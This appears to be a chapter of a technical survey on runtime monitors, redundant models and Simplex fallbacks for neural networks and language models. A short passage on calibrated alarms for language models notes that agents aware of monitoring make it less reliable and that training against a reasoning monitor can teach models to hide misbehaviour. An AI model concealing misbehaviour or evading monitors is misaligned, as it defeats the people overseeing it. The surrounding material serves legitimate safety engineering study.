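A monitor can be more selective if engineers can state what the output has to satisfy. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a method called FAME, which turns such rules into monitoring programs. Engineers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a language for describing how measured quantities may change over time. One example is

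G((distance < 30 and pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8)).

G means "at all times" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some moment in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever the network reports a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. The monitor stores only the recent values that the rule needs. In Yang and Wang's test, it used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time.

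Yang and Wang tested a similar rule on a pedestrian-detection network in a simulated car. While a pedestrian was less than 30 metres ahead, the network had to detect them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The test included 100 runs in ordinary conditions and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult runs, the network violated the rule without giving any warning, which they call a *silent failure*. The monitor detected 29 of these (93.5%). In one run, glare from a low sun made the network lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it was tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

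The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.6% for the true false-alarm rate. (The 3/n bound gives 3% because it is one-sided.) The data are therefore compatible with one false alarm in every 28 runs, which would be far too many for a monitor that triggers emergency braking. The same method gives an interval of 79% to 99% for the detection rate. Both intervals assume that the roads where people use the car resemble the simulated ones, and the false-alarm interval covers only runs with clear visibility.

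In the two runs that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects that the network labels as pedestrians, so these errors did not violate it. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this because it knows which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another source for that information. Yang and Wang also counted failures by the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5% coverage applies only to violations of that rule. Coverage of all the detector's dangerous errors could be much lower.

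FAME raises an alarm once the network's output has violated a rule. Lin and colleagues try to raise it earlier, by predicting how the machine will move. For the cart and pole, they define the *robustness value* as the smallest value that either

12 − |angle| or 2.4 − |position|

takes over the next 20 steps. If the predicted angle never exceeds 5 degrees and the cart moves at most 1.9 units from the centre, the two margins are 7 and 0.5, so the robustness value is 0.5. A positive value means that the rule will hold, provided the prediction is correct.

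Because predictions can be wrong, the monitor calculates a range for the robustness value. It adjusts the width of this range after every step by the formula

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the permitted share of misses, for example 0.1, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. The error eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δₜ, which makes the next range wider. Over time, the share of misses approaches δ no matter how the inputs change, so the data in operation do not need to resemble the training data.

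This guarantee concerns a long-run average, so all the misses could occur during the same dangerous minute. With δ and the starting value both at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, the share of misses can differ from 0.1 by up to 0.091 over 1,000 steps and by up to 0.0091 over 10,000 steps. The monitor also needs feedback afterwards on whether its range was correct. This feedback is available for the car's own movement, but not for a pedestrian the monitor missed. Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitor receives the positions of the machine and all obstacles without error.

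### Calibrated alarms for language models

A language model produces its output in steps, so a monitor can stop it partway. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor of this kind. After each step, another model, the *verifier*, estimates the probability that the output so far is correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ.

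To choose λ, engineers collect outputs and have each one labelled as safe or unsafe. Suppose n of them are safe and a particular threshold would raise an alarm on k of these. To limit the average false-alarm rate to ε, engineers pick the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The 1 added to k counts the next output as a false alarm. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, no threshold can meet that limit, because even zero false alarms would give a fraction above 0.05.

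This limit holds on average over all the sets of labelled outputs engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below ε with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With 99 safe outputs, this version would permit only one false alarm instead of four, by an exact binomial calculation. The stricter threshold detects fewer unsafe outputs.

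Both versions assume that the labelled outputs are *exchangeable* with later ones, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. This assumption fails if users start asking about other subjects or an attacker looks for requests that mislead the verifier. The monitored model can also change its behaviour. Großmann cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents have information about it, and that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can encourage it to conceal misbehaviour.

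Even when the assumption holds, the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor detects at a given limit on false alarms depends on the verifier. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals on mathematical problems, using Mistral-7B, a small language model that solved 26% of them. At a false-alarm level of about 30%, the monitor detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions when it used a separate verifier, but only about half when it used the probabilities that Mistral-7B assigned to its own words. Those probabilities measure how expected a word is in its context, and a false statement can consist entirely of expected words.

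The results for harmful content varied in the same way. A verifier trained specially for one dataset detected nearly all the harmful content in it. A general-purpose verifier detected less than 80% in conversations where people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. On the mathematical problems, the single-threshold monitors raised correct alarms after about half of the steps on average. An alarm at that point spares a user the rest of a wrong solution, but an agent may already have deleted a file.

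A fixed false-alarm rate also becomes more of a burden as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, the other model in the test, solved 90% of the problems. In 1,000 solutions, a 30% false-alarm rate would flag 270 of the 900 correct ones, with only 100 wrong ones to detect. Engineers can instead limit the share of missed errors by applying the same kind of calculation to the unsafe outputs, but they then have to accept however many false alarms result.

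### What theory rules out

Better verifiers and more data could improve these results, but some versions of the detection problem have no general solution. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program will harm people. The proof works like that of Rice's theorem, with a harmful action in place of the unsafe program. A perfect judge of harm could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

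Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every Turing machine and may receive any input. They define containment as stopping a program whenever it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. A monitor that sometimes stops a harmless program does not meet this strict definition, although it may be acceptable in practice. A monitor also does not always have to predict what a program will do, since an operating system can refuse a forbidden operation when the program requests it. But it is often unclear which operations to forbid, because the same e-mail can be harmless or disastrous depending on who receives it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted classes of programs, but consider those classes too limited for superintelligence.

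A different limit applies to monitors that have to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) proves that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, a detector trained only on familiar data cannot, in general, approach the best possible result as the amount of data grows.

Suppose, for example, that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all inputs in operation are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between 9 and 11, a detector should reject everything above 9, because unfamiliar numbers are five times as common as familiar ones between 9 and 10. If they lie between 20 and 30, it should accept the numbers from 9 to 10. The training data contain only familiar numbers, so they are the same in both cases and cannot determine which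 rule is right, however many numbers they include.

Fang and colleagues also find that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Without overlap, detectors built from fully connected layers can learn the task if and only if the number of different inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of 3,000,000 possible colour images with a million pixels, so the theorem may help little in practice. Other conditions are more useful. For example, detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

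Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learning, where one number of training examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under non-uniform learning, which is a weaker requirement. Weakening the requirement does not help in the example with overlapping numbers, because additional familiar data contain no information about the unfamiliar inputs.

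Whether a detector can identify false statements depends mainly on whether it receives examples of errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, represent all true statements as an unknown set K from a known list of candidate sets, and everything a language model can output as a set G. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a particular statement belongs to G or to a candidate set. After each step, it reports whether G contains any false statement. It succeeds if its answers are correct from some point on.

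Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can do this exactly when a learner could identify K itself from the same examples, which is impossible for most collections of candidates. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, the candidates for K are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the set of all whole numbers is also a candidate. The language model can output every number. We show the detector the number 1 until it reports that the model makes false statements, which it must eventually do because K could be {1}. We then show it 2 until it reports this again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K can be the set of all whole numbers, in which case the model never makes a false statement but the detector reports infinitely often that it does.

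(Karbasi and colleagues give another example, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and state that no detector exists for it. That appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies K, and by their own theorem a detector then exists.)

Detection becomes possible when the detector is also given labelled errors. If every possible statement eventually appears with a label "true" or "false", the detector only has to check whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false. If the model can make a false statement, the detector will find one after finitely many steps, though the theorem sets no limit on how many. If it cannot, the detector never raises an alarm. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, how much computation it needs, and what happens if some labels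 are wrong. Their detector also judges a model as a whole, whereas a runtime monitor has to judge a single new answer, which probably nobody has labelled.

Computing time also limits error detection. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs can be intractable too.

Despite these results, a monitor can check a stated property of values it can observe. Comparing an output with two inputs always takes two steps, whatever program produced the output, so the halting problem does not arise. The monitor does not have to determine whether the inputs are familiar. It also does not have to learn the rule from examples, because engineers supply it. However, the property must concern a limited period, because a monitor can detect that a car has left its lane but cannot confirm from a finite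 observation that the car never will.

The same limits apply when the property depends on something the monitor cannot observe. To check that a car brakes for every pedestrian, the monitor must first determine from sensor readings whether a pedestrian is there, which is the detector's task. If a person behind an umbrella produces the same sensor readings as an umbrella on a stand, no monitor that relies on those readings can distinguish the two, whatever its threshold.

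## Redundant models and the errors they share

A system can also look for errors without a rule for correct outputs by running several components on the same input and comparing their answers. If one pedestrian detector reports a person and another does not, at least one is wrong. But comparing their answers does not reveal the error when both miss the same person.

Engineers have used this approach for ordinary software since the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all N versions in parallel. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, distinguish random diversity, where the teams just work separately, from enforced diversity, where they must use different algorithms or data structures. They also describe the *recovery block*, in which a spare version runs only after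 a check detects an error in the main one.

### Masking an error and detecting it

With three versions, a voter can pass on the majority's answer, which *masks* an error in any one version and lets the service continue. With two versions, a disagreement reveals an error but doesn't mask it, so the system needs something safe to do next.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples of using two programs to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and backup procedures allowed a safe landing. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

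Two versions expose an error even when both are wrong, if their answers differ, but they interrupt the service more often. If each errs independently on one input in 100, at least one errs on about 2% of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, count even a detected disagreement as a failure of the redundant system, because they assume nothing else could take over a critical function.

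When the outputs are numbers, correct versions rarely agree to the last digit, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The first section gave two networks that compute the larger of two numbers, one exactly and one approximately. For the inputs −10 and −20, their outputs are −10 and 10.061, and any sensible tolerance is enough to detect the error. For the inputs 4 and 93, their outputs are 93 and 92.79, and a tolerance of 0.5 is too loose to detect the error.

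### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three versions errs with probability p, independently of the others, and that wrong versions give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes/no question. The majority is wrong if exactly two versions err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together this is

3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, so voting makes errors about 34 times rarer.

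Now let one tenth of each version's errors be *common-cause errors*, which all three versions make together because they share the cause. The common cause strikes with probability 0.001, and otherwise each version errs separately with probability 0.009. The majority is wrong with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

This is about four times the figure for independent errors, and four fifths of it comes from the common cause. Voting still reduces errors to an eighth of what a single version would make. Adding more versions helps little, because five give 0.00101 and no number of versions can get below 0.001.

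### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

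Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence implies that no program fails on a given input with probability

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

Adding up the similar products for exactly one failure gives P₁. Two or more programs then fail together with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, which works out to about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. To see whether chance could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson computed

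z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of inputs and K the number with joint failures. If failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only about once in 100 such experiments. It was 100.51.

Some of the joint failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these shared faults always appeared in programs from both universities.

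Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. They had originally concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. They did not know whether the result extends to other programs, but they still recommended waiting for more evidence before using the technique where a failure could endanger lives.

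### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee explain why programmers who never meet still produce versions that fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible versions that fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. Independence would give only (E[θ])². The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, and in most real tasks some inputs are harder than others. The versions are independent in how people wrote them, but if one version has failed, the input is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail too.

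The benefit of voting therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. In every row of the table below, a single version errs on 1% of inputs on average.

| Inputs on which errors occur | Share of versions that err on them | Probability of a wrong majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1% | 0.0003 |
| One in 10 | 10% | 0.0028 |
| One in 50 | 50% | 0.0100 |
| One in 80 | 80% | 0.0112 |

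If half of all versions err on the hard inputs, voting does not reduce errors. If 80% do, voting makes errors slightly more frequent, and adding versions increases them further because the wrong answer wins the vote more often. For pedestrian detectors, people behind large umbrellas could be such an input if nobody's training images include them.

Engineers would therefore have to measure how often versions fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. By the 3/n bound, testing whether joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

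### What networks can have in common

To measure how strongly two networks' errors are related, one can compare the probability p₁₂ that both are wrong with the product of their error rates p₁ and p₂:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂)/√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This correlation, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks err on exactly the same inputs. In the voting example, where one tenth of the errors had a common cause, φ is only about 0.1, but wrong majorities are four times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent.

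Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, used related measures to examine which similarities between models lead to shared errors. They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 images of common objects and tested them on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks, a design made for images, were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other kinds of model. Using a different architecture therefore made errors less correlated, even with the same training data. Correlations were more widespread among language models trained further on the same financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' shared transformer design.

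Li and colleagues also adapted the same base models to several different tasks. In most cases, the error rates rose and fell together from one base model to the next. This suggests that a weak base model worsens all the models adapted from it, but it does not show that those models err at the same moment, which is what matters for voting. They used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate, so the correlations between well-trained models may differ.

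Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that buying models from two suppliers does not guarantee different errors, because both models may have been trained on the same public text and code. When one model checks another's work, he proposes testing for shared errors by dividing the checker's miss rate on the other model's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source. If a checker misses 10% of independently planted bugs but 30% of the bugs the other model wrote, the ratio is 3, and the checker gives much less protection than its results on the planted bugs suggest.

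Networks can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) calculates the smallest number of upstream faults that can reach enough voters to decide a vote. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five models, and three of the five read the same outdated measurement. That one fault can decide the vote, even if all five models come from different suppliers. Adding more models while still requiring only three approvals cannot raise the minimum above one. The paper supports this with proofs and simulations, not measurements on real models.

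Finally, all versions normally share the same specification. If that specification requires only that the output be at least as large as both inputs, three networks can all return 10 for the inputs −10 and −20 and still satisfy it.

### Programs written by language models

Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, but a language model can write another version in minutes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, therefore repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to each of the 69 combinations of 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that remained after 200 acceptance tests ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if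 the programs failed independently.

Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most widespread mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of 5.05, but a circle of radius 1 can contain them.

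Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members of a group failed on the same input. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The means are correct but make grouping programs look too effective. The median is zero for both single programs and groups because 27 of the 48 programs never failed. One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program mean of 387.44. In a group, two better programs almost always outvote it. Without this program, the mean would be 173 for a single program and about 136 for a group.

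The second estimate assumes that 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs, and it fits the published figures closely. At least two of these programs appear in 5,406 of the 17,296 groups, which gives an average of 5,406 × 419/17,296 = 130.96 failures per group. Almost all the failures that remain after voting therefore seem to come from one shared set of errors. Voting protected well against one unusually bad program but did little against a mistake that many programs shared. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so an engineer who knew this could have used any of them without voting.

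Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered many more tasks. Twelve language models solved 224 programming contest problems in five languages. The team discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests, this is 0.9.

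The observed overlap was about two standard deviations above the prediction on ordinary tests and 3.4 above it on extreme cases, such as the largest permitted input. This comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict some excess for human programmers too. But the programs' mistakes had more in common than the test results suggested. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of them stemmed from the same flawed approach.

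Majority voting raised the average reliability, measured as the share of cases in which every test passed, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
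| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Using different programming languages helped less than using different models, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS reached a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 when combined with GPT-4.1-mini.

Majority voting can be less accurate than the strongest model alone, even if all errors are independent. If one model errs with probability 0.01 and two others each err with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong with probability 0.043, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one.

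### Whether better models make more similar errors

According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. They corrected their measure for chance agreement, because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. For example, two such models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues argue that the trend undermines the use of one model to oversee another.

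By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger of their twelve models had failure patterns less like those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The tasks and measures differed, so both findings may be right. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models available at the time, and their comparison gives little evidence of how errors change between model generations. Anyone who relies on several models should probably measure their joint errors again after each upgrade.

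### Voting on open-ended text

The voting experiments with programs had an advantage because a computer can compare their outputs directly. When language models answer in ordinary sentences, a person or a system has to judge which answers mean the same thing.

Suppose three models give the maximum load of a bridge as "10 tonnes", "10,000 kg" and "10 tons". A voter that compares characters finds three different answers and no majority. A voter that compares meanings should match the first two but not the third, because an American ton is about 907 kg. If it matches all three, it wrongly reports a unanimous vote.

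Similarity also does not always divide answers into clear groups. With a tolerance of 0.5, 9.0 agrees with 9.4, and 9.4 agrees with 9.8, but 9.0 and 9.8 disagree. Taking the median, 9.4, avoids the problem for numbers, but sentences have no median. Engineers can instead ask for a fixed format, such as a number in kilograms or a choice from a list. For long answers, another language model often judges whether they agree, and it can make the same errors as the models that wrote them.

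If models' errors were independent, agreement on a free-text answer would be strong evidence that it was correct, because there are many possible wrong answers and two mistaken models would rarely give the same one. Models that share a misconception can give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is no longer strong evidence. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) cites work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues in which polling language models about what is true could fail to improve on a single answer and could amplify shared misconceptions.

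He and Yu consider what this means for systems in which several AI agents must approve a change, such as one to a company's servers. Established voting protocols tolerate a limited number of voters that behave arbitrarily or maliciously, but assume that all the others judge correctly. He and Yu add a limit on how many well-behaved voters may approve the same invalid change. If one voter may be malicious and two others may make the same mistake, an invalid change can collect three approvals, so the system must require at least four. Setting this threshold requires estimating from labelled examples how many voters may share a mistake, and a higher threshold makes it harder for valid changes to pass.

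### When redundancy is still worth having

Redundancy still helps when errors are correlated, but less than it would if they were independent. In the example with a common cause, using three versions still reduced the error rate by a factor of eight. Voting also helps when nobody knows in advance which version is bad, as with the program that failed 10,469 times. Baudry and Monperrus describe a system by Oberheide and colleagues that ran several antivirus programs in parallel. It detected 98% of 7,220 malware samples and did better than a single antivirus program in 35% of cases.

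The benefit can be larger if the components work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that people develop by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities of methods A and B on input x, both versions fail with average probability

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

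The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than two independent versions would.

Suppose a camera network errs half the time on dark roads, which make up 2% of all situations, and a radar errs half the time near metal guard rails, which make up another 2%. Each has an error rate of 1%, so if their errors were independent, they would err together in 0.01% of situations. If no dark road has guard rails, they never err together. But if half of the dark roads have guard rails, and the two err independently on those roads, they err together in 0.25% of situations. Engineers therefore have to measure the joint error rate even for components that look very different.

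The second component can also be an ordinary program, such as one that compares two numbers or checks the geometry of a planned path. It has no training data, so it cannot inherit the network's gaps. Ghanem similarly notes that, for the kinds of error they cover, program analysers and formal proofs do not share a language model's blind spots. But an ordinary program cannot recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, so it can check only part of what the network does.

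With only two components, there is no majority when they disagree. A car that brakes whenever either the camera network or the radar reports a pedestrian misses fewer people, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Braking only when both report a pedestrian reduces false alarms but misses more people. The car can also treat the disagreement as an alarm and switch to a fallback, as the A310 did.

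## Recovery by fallback, safe states and undoing actions

A fallback can prevent a failure only if it takes over in time. This is easy for the network that approximates the larger of two numbers, because the system can replace an output that is too small before anything uses it. But a car cannot change its speed at once. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

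### The Simplex architecture

In the *Simplex architecture*, a neural network or another controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. The fallback is a second controller, simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in certain states. A switch, which engineers also verify, decides at every step which controller is in charge, and it changes to the fallback before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback might not keep it safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene.

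A state is *recoverable* if the fallback, taking over now, would keep the machine out of every unsafe state from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the set R of recoverable states precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after command a, and let β(s) be the fallback's command in state s. Then R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and has this property:

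if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

At each step, the switch calculates f(s, a) for the command a that the network proposes. If the result is in R, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The safety guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the machine starts in R. If the switch accepts the network's command, the next state is in R because the switch has just checked this. If it rejects the command, the next state is in R because the fallback never leaves R. Every later state is therefore in R, and none of them is unsafe. The proof uses no property of the network, so it holds for a network of any size, even one that outputs random numbers, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

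### The last moment to brake

Suppose the car's fallback always brakes as hard as possible. The car travels at speed v, the brakes take a time t to respond, and they then slow the car by a fixed amount a every second. The car covers the distance vt before the brakes respond. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). With an obstacle at distance d, the state is recoverable if

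d ≥ vt + v²/(2a).

In the earlier example, the car travels at 50 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s² and has a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, so the fallback could wait about 1.9 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car needs 16.6 metres to stop, and the fallback can wait only about 1.7 seconds.

| Speed and road | Before the brakes respond | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 2.8 m | 13.8 m | 16.6 m |
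| 50 km/h, wet (braking at 4 m/s²) | 2.8 m | 24.1 m | 26.9 m |
| 100 km/h, dry | 5.6 m | 55.1 m | 60.7 m |

The switch has to check one step ahead, because the car keeps moving while it carries out the network's next command. Suppose the switch checks ten times a second and the network wants to accelerate by 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car would be 1.4 metres closer to the pedestrian and slightly faster, and it would need another 17.2 metres to stop. The switch must therefore reject the command if the pedestrian is less than 18.6 metres away.

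One can also solve the inequality for v, which gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

At a distance of 10 metres, this is about 38 km/h. A system could limit the network's speed to this value instead of taking over completely, which would make the intervention less abrupt.

The calculation depends on the deceleration a, which is part of the model f. If a is set for a dry road but the road is wet, the switch waits until the pedestrian is 16.6 metres away, and the car hits them at about 33 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. Engineers can assume a wet road in every calculation, but the fallback would then interrupt the network more often than necessary on dry roads.

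The guarantee also holds only if the machine starts in a recoverable state and nothing outside the model pushes it out. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car, the state is unrecoverable at once. To avoid this, the car would have to slow down near anyone who might step out, and its model would have to predict how people move. Musau and colleagues had to make such a prediction for a one-tenth-scale race car. Their switch calculates all positions the car could reach in the next moments, allowing for uncertain measurements, and calls the fallback if any overlaps with an obstacle. It assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction for that short time, an assumption that may not hold for a pedestrian.

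### Two learned controllers on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex architecture for two machines with neural controllers. Each machine used one chip to run two isolated software environments. The network ran in an ordinary Linux environment that the designers treated as untrustworthy, while the switch, the fallback and motor control ran in the other.

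The first machine was a pendulum that a motor keeps upright by turning a horizontal arm. Its state x consists of two angles and their rates of change, which the switch combines into a single number, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed matrix of weights. When this number is below 1, the fallback can bring the pendulum back upright. The switch handed control to the fallback when the number reached 1 and returned it to the network only when the number fell below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the two controllers alternate rapidly. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, the fallback steadied it, and the network took over again.

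Timing was tight because the system needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to answer in 10,000 measurements. The switch also checked for missing answers, so a late answer would have triggered the fallback too.

Nesti and colleagues left out the method's check of the state to which the next command would lead. Their switch checked only the pendulum's current state. They acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum past recovery before the switch reacts. They accepted this risk because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and no command did this in their experiments. However, the induction argument does not hold for a switch that checks only the current state.

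The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive along a corridor using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The fallback limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost of three zones around obstacles and to 1 m/s in the middle zone, and stopped it in the innermost. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two LiDAR readings. In another run, a simulated attacker doubled the speeds that the network requested. The fallback limited these speeds near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

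The rover's wheels slipped on the smooth floor, so Nesti and colleagues chose the speed limits by experiment rather than from a formula. They kept the side zones smaller than the front one because larger side zones would have stopped the rover needlessly many times in a corridor only two metres wide.

### How much performance remains

A switch that always chooses the fallback is safe but never uses the network, so the design is useful only if the network stays in control much of the time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured this trade-off in simulations of a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. They trained one network fully and stopped training another early to provoke errors. The table shows the results on a track with sharp corners.

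| Controller | Largest deviation from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| The same network with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| The same network with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Standard controller without learning | 0.734 m | 0.949 m/s |

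Simplex kept both networks within the limit. But on this track the combined system was hardly faster than the fallback alone and followed the path less closely, so the networks contributed almost nothing. The standard controller in the last row also stayed within the limit and was nearly twice as fast. On a track with gentle curves, the fully trained network with Simplex was about 9% faster than the fallback.

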